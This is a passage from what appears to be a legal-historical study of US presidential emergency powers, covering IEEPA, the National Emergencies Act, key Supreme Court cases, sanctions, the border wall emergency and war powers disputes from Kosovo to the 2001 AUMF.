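Before presidents had to name the statutes they were using, any emergency declaration activated emergency provisions throughout the U.S. Code, whether or not they had anything to do with the crisis. A declaration over a postal strike could therefore give the president powers that Congress had meant for a war. Under the new rule, Congress and the public could at least see which laws were in use. But those laws did not have to fit the emergency, and a president could add more later.

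The act also canceled the powers based on the four old emergencies, but only after two years, because many agencies relied on emergency laws for their daily work and needed time to ask Congress for permanent ones. Congress immediately repealed the military-zone law used in the internment. It exempted eight groups of provisions from the act, including section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, the law behind the embargo on Cuba.

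### IEEPA

That exemption lasted little more than a year. In December 1977, *Public Law 95-223* (1977) limited section 5(b) to wartime and created IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. Controls already in force against particular countries could continue, but after September 1978 the president had to determine each year that they served the national interest.

To use IEEPA, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's national security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president must then declare a national emergency over that threat and can use the powers only to deal with it. A new threat requires a new declaration, a rule that would have stopped President Johnson from relying on the Korean War emergency in 1968.

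The powers are now in section 1702 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The president can investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in foreign currency, bank transfers that involve a foreign interest, and the import or export of money and securities. If a foreign country or one of its citizens has any interest in a property, he can also "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" almost anything anyone might do with it. So he can freeze a bank account, block the sale of a company or stop a shipment.

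Congress took most of this wording from section 5(b) but left out some powers. Under the 1977 text, the president could block foreign property but could not take ownership of it, or regulate purely domestic bank transfers or the hoarding of gold. Roosevelt could not have used IEEPA to shut the banks to ordinary American customers in 1933, or to stop Americans from owning gold.

The original act had two exemptions. A president could not use it to regulate personal communications, such as letters and phone calls, that transferred nothing of value. He also could not use it to block donations of food, clothing, medicine and similar goods meant to relieve suffering, unless he decided that the donations would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, that someone had coerced the donor or recipient, or that the donations would endanger American troops in or near combat.

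IEEPA also requires the president to consult Congress where possible, to explain at once why he is using the powers, and to report every six months. It has no clause for ending an emergency, because Congress relied on the one in the National Emergencies Act.

### A vote the president could not veto

All three laws therefore depended on the concurrent resolution. A clause that lets Congress cancel an executive action this way, without the president's signature, is called a legislative veto. Congress often used such clauses in these years. In 1975, according to Deschler's Precedents, it approved an early-warning system in the Sinai desert, staffed partly by American civilians, and gave itself the power to bring them home by concurrent resolution.

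The legislative veto was attractive because it let a simple majority take back a power that a simple majority had granted, even if the president wanted to keep it.

Suppose that President Carter had declared an emergency in April 1978, frozen a foreign country's assets under IEEPA and lost the support of most of Congress. A representative introduces a concurrent resolution to end the emergency on Monday, May 1, and it goes to a committee that day. The National Emergencies Act set these deadlines:

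| Step | Days allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| House committee reports the resolution | 15 | May 16 |
| House votes | 3 | May 19 |
| Senate committee reports the resolution | 15 | June 3 |
| Senate votes | 3 | June 6 |

If every member had voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended the emergency within 36 days. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. If the two chambers had passed different texts, a conference committee would have had six days to reconcile them, and the chambers would have had six more to vote on the result.

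Congress would also have needed to add a sentence about the frozen assets. IEEPA let a president keep property frozen after an emergency ended if he thought this necessary because of claims involving the foreign country, unless Congress denied him that option in the resolution itself.

The plan was limited even as written. A majority in either chamber could avoid the subject by setting the deadlines aside in a recorded vote, and nothing in the act prevented Carter from declaring a new emergency the next day.

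The larger problem was that the Constitution requires measures with the force of law to go to the president for signature or veto. Antonin Scalia, then a senior Justice Department lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, raised this objection before a House subcommittee in 1975. He added that Congress would presumably want the rest of the act to survive if a court struck down the clause. In a signing statement that Cannon had recommended, Ford also called the clause unconstitutional and said he expected the other provisions to remain in force without it.

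Congress had been warned, but it included no fallback for the clause in the National Emergencies Act or IEEPA. After the Supreme Court rejected legislative vetoes in 1983, the War Powers Resolution still had its 60-day limit, which applies without a vote. Under the emergency laws, Congress could act only by passing an ordinary bill, which the president could veto. A fixed expiry date that only a new law could extend would have survived the ruling.

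### What the laws left undefined

Congress deliberately left "emergency" undefined in the National Emergencies Act. The House version had included a general provision on when a president could declare one. The Senate Committee on Government Operations removed it because the language was so broad and unclear that a president might treat it as a new grant of power. The committee left the matter to the individual statutes that confer emergency powers. Its worry was reasonable, but most of those statutes set no test of their own. IEEPA does require an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, but it does not define the phrase, and the president decides whether a threat qualifies.

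The War Powers Resolution has a similar gap. It never defines "hostilities", although the 60-day clock can start only once forces are in hostilities or about to be. Nixon complained in his veto message, with some justification, that the bill was vague about when the 60-day rule would apply. That vagueness later helped his successors argue that some of their military operations did not amount to hostilities.

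Renewal is probably the weakest part of the emergency laws. The special committee had urged Congress to put an end date on future grants of power, noting that Britain fought the Second World War without giving its prime minister such powers for more than 30 days at a time. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can postpone the end date as often as he likes without giving a reason. The six-month review adds little, since each chamber must only "meet to consider a vote" and nothing happens if it fails to meet. Under these rules, Roosevelt's banking emergency could still have lasted from 1933 to 1976 if Congress had not acted and the White House had published 43 annual notices.

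## National emergencies and sanctions, 1979 to 2024

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979, and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Carter declared the first national emergency under the new laws, invoked IEEPA and froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Every president since has renewed the emergency each year, and it has now lasted longer than the banking emergency that Roosevelt declared in 1933.

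The hostages came home in January 1981 under an agreement that Algeria brokered, and the frozen money was a large part of the bargain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024), $5.1 billion repaid loans from American banks, $2.8 billion went back to Iran, $1 billion went into an account to pay other American claims, and $2 billion stayed frozen. The United States also promised to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague.

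### Dames & Moore and the meaning of silence

Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, had done site studies for a planned nuclear power plant in Iran and claimed that it was owed about $3.4 million. It sued, and a federal court attached the property of several Iranian banks, holding it as security for any judgment. To carry out the hostage agreement, Carter canceled such attachments and ordered banks to hand over the Iranian assets. President Reagan then suspended the claims themselves, and the company sued the government.

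The case moved quickly because Iran could treat the agreement as broken if the assets did not arrive by July 19, 1981. The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument in late June and ruled for the government on July 2.

The attachments were the easy issue because IEEPA lets a president "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its transfer. The company had also obtained its attachments under a license that the Treasury could revoke at any time. Carter was therefore acting with the approval of Congress, the situation in which Jackson had ranked presidential power highest.

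Reagan's suspension of the claims was harder to justify. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, concluded that IEEPA did not authorize it, because a lawsuit to establish a debt is not a transaction in Iranian property. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which tells presidents to use whatever means they think necessary, short of war, to free wrongly imprisoned citizens. Rehnquist was reluctant to rely on that act because Congress had written it to deal with countries that refused to recognize the citizenship of naturalized Americans.

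The Court upheld the suspension anyway. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement, including at least ten times since 1952. Congress knew about the practice and in 1949 had set up a commission to distribute the proceeds. Rehnquist also thought the two statutes showed that Congress accepted broad presidential discretion in this area, even though neither covered what Reagan had done. He added that Congress's failure to grant a specific power does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security.

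Truman had also reported to Congress, which did not respond, but Congress had already set other procedures for his problem. Earlier presidents had done what Reagan did for decades, which is much better evidence of congressional consent than silence alone. The opinion's reliance on statutes that fell short of authorizing the act is troubling, because Congress has granted broad powers on almost every foreign policy subject and a president's lawyers can nearly always find a statute close to what he wants to do. Rehnquist wrote that the Court was laying down no general guidelines, but later lawyers can still use his method.

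### Chadha and the missing signature

The legislative veto ended with a case about one man's deportation. Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born man with a British passport, had overstayed a student visa. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation after finding that it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision. In December 1975, a few days before the deadline, a House subcommittee chairman introduced a resolution to reverse the decisions for Chadha and five other people. The House passed it without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed copy.

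In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had in effect made law, because without the veto clause Congress could have forced Chadha's deportation only by passing a statute. The House therefore had to follow the Constitution's procedure for statutes, which requires a vote in both chambers and then presentation to the president. The vote was 7 to 2 (Project On Government Oversight, *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha*). The veto clause in the National Emergencies Act required both chambers to act but bypassed the president, so it failed under the same reasoning.

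Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that nearly 200 statutes had similar clauses. He thought Congress would now have to choose between withholding powers the government needed and granting them with no practical way to control their use.

In August 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act by replacing "concurrent" resolution with "joint" resolution, which let the president veto a resolution ending an emergency. IEEPA still refers to a concurrent resolution. Two men convicted of violating sanctions later argued that this clause made all of IEEPA invalid. In 1993 a federal appeals court agreed that the clause was unconstitutional, but it kept the rest of IEEPA, as the act requires, and upheld the convictions.

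Between 1976 and 2018, members of Congress introduced only one resolution to end a national emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. It concerned President George W. Bush's suspension of a wage law after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The House never took it up, and Bush restored the law within two months.

### How the emergencies multiplied

The House committee that wrote IEEPA said that emergencies "are by their nature rare and brief". By January 15, 2024, presidents had declared 79 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, 69 of them using IEEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of the 42 still in force, 39 rested on IEEPA. The Brennan Center's *President's Extraordinary Sanctions Powers* (2021) found a similar share, with IEEPA the sole or main authority in 65 of 71 declarations.

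IEEPA emergencies last more than nine years on average. Until recently, the average rose each decade, from four years for those declared in the 1980s to 11 for the 1990s and 15 for the 2000s. Emergencies that presidents declared for purposes other than sanctions lasted about three years on average.

The number of declarations exaggerates the growth in power. Presidents declared four emergencies in the four decades before IEEPA and used them for many unrelated purposes. IEEPA, by contrast, requires a new declaration for each new threat. The count also includes some repeats. In June 2012 an emergency over Russian uranium lapsed because the White House did not publish the renewal notice on time, and President Obama declared a new one four days later.

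The long duration of these emergencies is harder to dismiss, but it has a practical cause. When an emergency ends, the government usually loses its authority to keep assets frozen under it, and the target can take its money back. A president who wants to keep sanctions on a warlord or a hostile government therefore has to keep renewing the emergency. Congress could fix this by passing a permanent law for long-running sanctions.

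The targets of sanctions have also changed. Carter and Reagan used IEEPA mainly against governments. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush declared the first emergency with no geographic limit, over the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and his successors declared others over terrorism, organized crime and hacking. President Clinton's 1995 order against Colombian drug traffickers listed "foreign persons". A June 2001 order on the Balkans left out the word "foreign", so the Treasury could use it to freeze the assets of American citizens.

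After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the president freeze property during an investigation and submit classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the other side. It also restored a limited power to confiscate foreign property during hostilities or after an attack, which Bush used in 2003 to take Iraqi government assets for reconstruction.

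Most people who challenged IEEPA sanctions in court lost. The Treasury froze the assets of the Oregon branch of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity, on suspicion of supporting terrorism, and over the next four years gave it only one document to explain why. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had violated the charity's right to due process. The charity still lost, because the court was confident that a fair procedure would have produced the same result and so called the violations harmless. A separate group that wanted to campaign alongside the charity won on free-speech grounds.

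### The travel ban

President Trump based his ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries on a 1952 immigration law, not on an emergency. The law lets a president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose entry he finds "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States". Courts blocked his first order within days of its signing in January 2017, and much of a replacement in March. The administration then reviewed how well foreign governments shared information about travelers, and in September issued a third version covering eight countries, including North Korea and Venezuela.

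In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the third version of President Trump's travel ban. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the relevant provision of the 1952 Immigration and Nationality Act "exudes deference to the President in every clause". The challengers also argued that the real motive was religious, because Trump had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the country. Roberts considered those statements but asked only whether the policy could plausibly serve a security purpose apart from them, a test that very few policies fail.

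The lower courts pushed the administration to narrow its order and give better reasons for it. The final policy still kept out most people from the listed countries until President Biden revoked it in January 2021.

### The border wall

Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, and the disagreement shut down part of the government for 35 days. Congress gave him $1.375 billion. On February 15, 2019, he signed the spending bill and declared a national emergency to get more money for the wall. He told reporters, "I didn't need to do this", and said he wanted to build the wall faster.

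The administration planned to spend about $8.1 billion. Most of it was unrelated to the emergency, according to a White House fact sheet posted by The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents.

| Source of money | Amount planned | Needed the emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for barriers | $1.375 billion | No |
| Property forfeited to the Treasury | $601 million | No |
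| Defense Department counterdrug fund, under section 284 of title 10 | Up to $2.5 billion | No |
| Military construction projects, under section 2808 of title 10 | $3.6 billion | Yes |

The counterdrug fund held less than $2.5 billion, so the Defense Department first had to transfer money from other accounts under section 8005 of its annual spending law. Elsea and Liu (2019), in *Legal Authority to Repurpose Funds for Border Barrier Construction*, explain that this section allows transfers only for "unforeseen military requirements" and never for an item that Congress has refused to fund. Section 2808 covers military construction that supports the armed forces in an emergency.

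Congress failed to override either of Trump's vetoes. The House passed the first resolution to end the emergency by 245 to 182, and the Senate passed it by 59 to 41. After Trump's veto, the House voted 248 to 181 to override, 38 votes short. The second resolution passed the Senate by 54 to 41 and the House by 236 to 174, but the Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override was seven votes short. Later in 2019 the House tried to ban the spending through the defense budget, but the final bill left out the ban and gave Trump another $1.375 billion for barriers.

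The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and a coalition of border communities sued in California. A federal judge ruled that the section 8005 transfers were unlawful and stopped the administration from spending the $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court suspended his order on July 26, 2019. In a one-paragraph explanation, *Trump v. Sierra Club* (2019) stated that the groups probably had "no cause of action", meaning no legal right to ask a court to enforce section 8005. It did not defend the transfers. The vote was 5 to 4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court allows border wall construction to continue* (2020), which covered a second order, issued a year later, that let the work continue.

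The House of Representatives sued to enforce its spending limits, but a judge dismissed the suit for lack of standing. An appeals court revived part of the suit in September 2020, after contractors had been building for about a year. Judges in Texas and California blocked the use of the emergency construction money in December 2019. The California judge put his order on hold during the appeal, and an appeals court suspended the Texas order a month later.

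Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office. By then the Defense Department had committed about $10 billion to the wall and paid out $5.3 billion of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Update on Military Funding for the Border Wall* (2021). The department had put off about 125 military construction projects to free $3.6 billion of the $10 billion. The other $6.4 billion or so came through the counterdrug law, which the president could have used even if Congress had ended the emergency. The Supreme Court never decided whether any of this was lawful.

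### TikTok and WeChat

In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign technology in American communications networks. On August 6, 2020, he used the same emergency to issue orders against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department then prohibited American companies from distributing the apps or providing the services that kept them running.

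An exemption that Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and widened in 1994 bars presidents from using the act to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the exchange of films, photographs, artworks, news feeds and other informational materials. The act's original exemption for personal communications that transfer nothing of value still applies.

The administration argued that it was regulating only dealings between businesses, and that any effect on users was incidental. Federal judges in Pennsylvania and Washington, DC, rejected this in two TikTok cases. They held that videos count as informational materials, and that a rule that makes an app unusable regulates its content at least indirectly. The administration also argued that the exemption for personal communications did not cover users' messages, because the messages had value to TikTok as a company. The Washington judge answered that every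 phone company and broadcaster gains something from its customers' presence, and that this reading would therefore eliminate the exemption.

A judge in California blocked the WeChat order on First Amendment grounds. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app, partly because China blocks the alternatives. The judge accepted that the government had a serious interest in keeping Americans' data from China. But she found only modest evidence that WeChat itself posed a threat, and noted that the government could have taken narrower steps, such as barring the app from official devices.

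Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on them. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in January 2025. The informational-materials exemption limits only what a president can do under IEEPA, so it did not prevent Congress from passing the law.

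### Student debt

Biden lost a case of his own in 2023, over his plan to cancel student debt. The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the education secretary "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs to protect borrowers in a war or national emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump's administration and then Biden's used it to extend a pause on loan payments. In August 2022 Biden's education secretary went much further, announcing a plan to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers and up to $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students. The plan covered about 43 million people and $430 billion in debt.

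Few people had standing to challenge the debt cancellation, since canceling someone's debt does not obviously injure anyone else. The Supreme Court unanimously held that two borrowers who complained of getting too little, or nothing, lacked standing. Missouri had standing because a loan-servicing company it had created stood to lose about $44 million a year in fees, and the state won its case.

In *Biden v. Nebraska* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the plan. Roberts wrote that to "modify" a program means to make modest changes, not to create a new one, and that the major questions doctrine also supported his reading. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress had deliberately used broad words because it could not know what the next emergency would require. Neither side disputed that the pandemic had been a national emergency.

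### What the presidents who lost had in common

No court in these cases ruled that a president's emergency was not real. Presidents lost when a judge could decide the case by reading a statute or the Constitution, without judging how serious the threat was. For example, IEEPA explicitly exempts films and news, and "modify" has an ordinary meaning. The travel ban rested on a law with almost no limits, so its challengers had little text to rely on.

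The government also lost to plaintiffs who could show a direct injury. App users were about to lose their means of communication, and Missouri's company was about to lose its fees. The border wall suits failed on this requirement, although several judges thought the spending was illegal. Timing also mattered. Judges blocked the TikTok and WeChat bans before they took full effect, but the Supreme Court let wall construction continue during the lawsuits, and a later ruling could not have recovered money already spent.

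Judges blocked the TikTok and WeChat orders even though the orders concerned Chinese companies and national security, so a foreign policy purpose did not guarantee that the president would win in court.

Congress never ended an emergency against a president's will in this period. Defenders of the system reply that Congress mostly did not want to. Nearly all these emergencies are sanctions programs, and Congress has repeatedly ordered presidents to use IEEPA for more of them. In 1986 it directed Reagan to use the act to help Haiti recover money its former dictator had allegedly stolen, and it waived the need for an emergency declaration. In 2023 House members introduced five resolutions to end IEEPA emergencies, including those over Syria, Yemen and Libya. They were the first such resolutions, and all five failed in the House, where a simple majority could have passed them, so the threat of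 a veto does not explain the result.

Congress has also overridden a president on sanctions. In September 1985 Reagan declared an emergency over South Africa and imposed limited sanctions while a bill he opposed was moving through Congress. The next year Congress passed a stronger law over his veto.

This is a good defense of the sanctions programs but a weaker one of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), because members of Congress who support freezing a warlord's bank account have not agreed to every other use the act's wording allows. In January 2024 the Congressional Research Service noted that no president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff, though Trump had threatened Mexico with one in 2019. It judged that a president probably could. Members had introduced bills to limit that use in three successive Congresses, but none had become law.

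## Military action without a vote of Congress, 1982 to 2024

Between 1975 and March 2017, presidents sent Congress 168 reports under the War Powers Resolution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, only one cited section 4(a)(1), the clause that starts the 60-day limit on unauthorized fighting. It concerned the recapture of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia in 1975, and President Ford filed it after the operation was over.

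Presidents usually say they are reporting "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution. The phrase should make no legal difference, because the resolution's 60-day clock runs whatever report the president sends. But in practice someone other than the president has to establish that the clock is running, and Congress did so only once in these decades. In 1982 President Reagan sent Marines to Lebanon as peacekeepers. After two of them died in fighting in August 1983, Congress passed a law stating that the clock had started on August 29. To get Reagan's signature, Congress also authorized the Marines to stay for 18 months. A suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen that October, and Reagan withdrew the force early the next year.

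Congress nearly started the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock again that autumn, when Reagan invaded Grenada with about 1,900 troops. The House voted 403 to 23 to start it, and the Senate voted 64 to 20 for a similar measure, but the two chambers never passed the same bill. The deadline may still have had some effect. The White House said no law was needed because the combat troops would be home within the 60 days, and they were.

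Presidents got a vote before the largest wars of the period. By the end of 1990 President George H. W. Bush had about 350,000 troops near Iraq and was still telling Congress that he did not think hostilities were imminent. In January 1991 he asked for a resolution of support, which passed the Senate 52 to 47. He said he had not needed it. President George W. Bush got a vote on Iraq in 2002 and said much the same. The legal arguments below come mostly from smaller operations.

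### Kosovo and the spending law

President Clinton and the NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, to stop its government's attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. On April 28 the House voted 427 to 2 against declaring war and 290 to 139 against ordering a withdrawal. A resolution supporting the air war then failed on a 213 to 213 tie. In May Congress passed an emergency spending law with billions of dollars for the operation. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on May 25, and the bombing continued for another two weeks.

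The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its most authoritative legal advice, had concluded that the spending law authorized the war. Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution seems to rule this out, because it says that nobody may infer permission to fight from a spending law unless that law expressly grants it. *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000), which the office wrote after the war to explain its advice, answers that one Congress cannot bind a later one. The Congress of 1999 could therefore authorize a war in any form it liked. Section 8 was only a background principle for interpreting the spending law, and the office thought Congress had clearly meant the bombing to continue.

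The Office of Legal Counsel was right that one Congress cannot bind a later one. Its claim that Congress meant to authorize the Kosovo air war by funding it is much weaker, because the House had declined to support the campaign three weeks before it voted for the money. Section 8 of the War Powers Resolution exists so that members can pay for troops already in combat without approving the war, a choice they did not have in Korea. Clinton relied instead on the argument that the resolution was constitutionally defective.

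### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

On March 19, 2011, the United States and its allies began air strikes on Libya, whose ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was about to attack the rebel city of Benghazi. NATO took over command within two weeks. American forces then mostly supplied intelligence, refueling and other support but continued to carry out drone strikes. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit passed on May 20 without a vote by Congress to authorize the operation.

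President Obama had no spending law to cite. His administration also accepted that Congress may set a 60-day limit, according to the legal site Lawfare, so it could not fall back on the usual argument that the limit was unconstitutional. It relied instead on the meaning of "hostilities", which the resolution does not define. In June it told Congress that the limit did not apply because there was no sustained fighting or exchange of fire with Libyan forces, no American ground troops were involved, and there was little risk of American casualties or escalation.

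Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this position before a Senate committee. According to JURIST's *State Department legal adviser* (2011), he gave four reasons, and the first was that the American mission was limited and supporting. Chesney (2011), in *An Overview of Harold Koh's Testimony on the WPR*, reports that Koh called "hostilities" an "ambiguous term of art" and said the record of what Congress had meant by it was indeterminate. In his prepared statement, *Libya and War Powers* (2011), Koh described the position as "carefully limited to the facts" of the operation.

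The legislative record is clearer than Koh allowed. In 1973 the House committee explained that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because "hostilities" was somewhat broader and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. Koh later conceded, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, that American forces had been in an "armed conflict" in Libya but not in "hostilities". He could reply that "armed conflict" has its own meaning in international law, but the administration still read "hostilities" as the narrower term, the reverse of the committee's explanation.

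Other government lawyers disagreed with him, and the journalist Charlie Savage reported that Obama had overruled lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments. emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing* adds that the committee invited those lawyers to testify and they declined. If a president can choose which lawyers' advice to follow, no single lawyer's advice constrains him much.

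Koh's argument depended heavily on the safety of American personnel. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the same reasoning could exempt drone strikes from the resolution, because the operators are far from the fighting. On this reading, a president needs a vote less often as the military gets better at fighting without exposing its own people.

President Biden's lawyers used another theory in 2024, when American forces repeatedly struck the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. They drew on a 1980 Justice Department opinion suggesting that strictly defensive action might not "introduce" forces into hostilities. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) reports that Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, thought the theory fit neither the law nor the facts.

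### The Justice Department's two-part test

The War Powers Resolution limits how long a president may fight without congressional approval. Whether the president may start fighting without that approval is a constitutional question. The Office of Legal Counsel's test for it, set out in *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011), requires that an operation serve an important national interest and that its expected "nature, scope, and duration" fall short of a war. The office uses "war" to mean a long and substantial engagement, typically one that puts American personnel at significant risk for a substantial period.

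For Libya, the office found two sufficient interests: regional stability and the credibility of the United Nations Security Council, which had authorized force. It concluded that the operation was not a war because Obama planned only air strikes and support missions, without ground troops or any attempt to take territory. It had earlier reached the same conclusion about plans to send up to 20,000 troops to Haiti in 1994 and about 20,000 to Bosnia in 1995.

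Syria was an easier case. On April 13, 2018, after a chemical attack on civilians near Damascus, President Trump ordered 105 missiles fired at three chemical-weapons sites. The missiles all landed within a few minutes, and no American aircraft entered Syrian airspace. The Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018) cites regional stability, the humanitarian crisis and the need to deter the use of chemical weapons. The office also considered whether Syria, Russia or Iran might retaliate and start a larger conflict, and accepted advice that this was unlikely.

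It is hard to think of an operation that would fail the national-interest requirement. The office wrote in 2018 that it was not trying to judge the worth of a president's reasons, which it saw as more a policy question than a legal one. The interests it accepts include helping allies and protecting American property.

The limit on nature, scope and duration is more meaningful. The office concedes that a president must go to Congress before a full-scale war, but it judges an operation by what the president expects at the start. In 2011 the office understood that removing Gaddafi was not a military objective of the Libya operation. The operation lasted 222 days, according to Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026), and ended after rebels overthrew and killed him.

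### Practice as a source of law

Both opinions depend on history. The Constitution does not specify who decides on a three-day bombing campaign, and there are almost no court rulings on the question. The Office of Legal Counsel therefore argues that long practice has to settle the question, and that this practice favors the president. It cites a count of at least 125 occasions on which presidents used the military without express authorization. Since 1973 presidents have sent Congress more than 80 reports of hostilities that did not rely on a statute. Presidents of both parties acted openly, and Congress usually funded the operations.

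The Supreme Court gives weight to settled practice when it divides power between the president and Congress, as it did in *Dames & Moore*, the case about claims against Iran, and in *Zivotofsky*. The War Powers Resolution also supports the argument that a president can sometimes begin fighting without Congress, since its 60-day limit would otherwise make little sense. A rule that ignored two centuries of conduct would mean that many presidents broke the law, including several whom Congress later thanked.

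The weakness in the Office of Legal Counsel's argument is how it counts precedents. Its 2018 opinion lists Truman's defense of South Korea beside brief rescue missions and retaliatory strikes, although its 2011 opinion had named Korea and Vietnam as the kind of major conflict for which Congress thought its own authorization most important. Both opinions also quote Robert Jackson, who wrote as attorney general in 1941 that presidents could send forces abroad to protect American interests. In the 1952 steel seizure case, Jackson, by then a Supreme Court justice, refused to treat his earlier advocacy as authority.

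Congress's silence is also poor evidence of consent, because members who object need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and courts rarely hear their lawsuits. Each operation that goes ahead under those conditions becomes another precedent for acting without a vote.

### The 2001 authorization

Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), a statute that permits a military campaign without a declaration of war. The vote was 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. The statute lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any country, group or person that "he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or that sheltered those who did. The force must be meant to stop the same parties from committing further international terrorism against the United States.

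The sentence names no enemy and no country, and the law has no end date. According to the Congressional Research Service, no earlier authorization had allowed force against "organizations or persons." The House rejected a motion that would have required the president to report every 60 days. The text's one real limit is that every target must have a connection to the September 11 attacks.

Executive lawyers loosened that limit by extending the AUMF to "associated forces", groups that had joined al-Qaeda or the Taliban in fighting the United States. The phrase is not in the AUMF. The lawyers borrowed the idea from the laws of war, which let a country fight its enemy's allies, and Congress endorsed it for detention in a 2011 defense law. By 2012 Obama was reporting "direct action" against al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which had formed in 2009, years after American forces began fighting in Afghanistan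 in October 2001.

The 2001 authorization was harder to apply to the Islamic State. The group grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, but al-Qaeda's leaders had disowned it by early 2014 and the two were fighting each other in Syria. When Obama began bombing the Islamic State that year, his lawyers argued that it was the same group the United States had fought in Iraq for a decade, and that the 2001 authorization still covered it despite its split with al-Qaeda. They also cited the 2002 authorization for the war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq. WRAL's *Trump Had Power to Attack Syria Without Congress, Justice Dept. Memo Says* reports that the Trump administration kept both arguments.

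Obama sent Congress a draft authorization against the Islamic State in February 2015 while maintaining that he did not need one. Congress never passed it. By the end of 2016 his administration was relying on the 2001 law for military action in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Many members of Congress supported these campaigns, and because the administration relied on the existing law, they avoided a vote that could be used against them later.

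### Why judges dismissed the war powers suits

Members of Congress sued repeatedly, and judges found a different reason each time not to decide.

In *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982), 29 members of Congress argued that military advisers in El Salvador were in or near hostilities and that Reagan should have reported this to Congress. Judge Joyce Hens Green treated the case as a political question and ruled that Congress, not a court, should resolve the disputed facts about the advisers' situation. Another 29 members had asked to join the case on Reagan's side. The administration kept the number of trainers at 55, so political pressure had some effect.

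*Dellums v. Bush* (1990) failed because it was not ripe, meaning it came too early. Representative Ron Dellums and 44 colleagues wanted an order stopping President Bush from attacking Iraqi forces without a vote of Congress. Judge Harold Greene found that a majority of Congress had not asked the court to act and that Bush had not yet clearly committed himself to war. But he rejected the administration's claim that the president alone could decide whether to go to war. *Dellums* is therefore the most encouraging of these cases for Congress, although a majority would have to sue after the president decided on war and before the first strike.

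The bombing of Yugoslavia had passed 60 days by the time of *Campbell v. Clinton*, so the facts were simple and the dispute was plainly ripe for a court to decide. The district court dismissed the suit in June 1999 because the members of Congress who sued lacked standing. An appeals court agreed in 2000, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Legislators who lose a vote, or never get one, have not suffered the kind of personal injury that lets them sue. Representative Dennis Kucinich and others sued over Libya in 2011 and also failed.

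A soldier ordered into an unauthorized war seems to have a better claim to a personal injury. In 2016 Nathan Smith, an Army captain serving in Kuwait, sued over the campaign against the Islamic State. He supported the campaign but said it violated his oath to the Constitution. A judge dismissed the case because Smith lacked standing and because it raised a political question. The case became moot on appeal when he left the Army.

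### The detention cases

By contrast, in cases about people the government detained in the same war, the Supreme Court ruled against the president in three major decisions in four years.

In late 2001, Afghan allies captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, and handed him over to US forces, who held him without charge as an enemy combatant. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a majority of the justices agreed that the 2001 AUMF allowed his detention, although the text does not mention detention. This satisfied a 1971 law against imprisoning citizens without an act of Congress, which Congress had passed with the wartime camps for Japanese Americans in mind. But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state of war "is not a blank check for the President", and the Court held that Hamdi was entitled to know the basis for his detention and to contest it before a neutral decision-maker.

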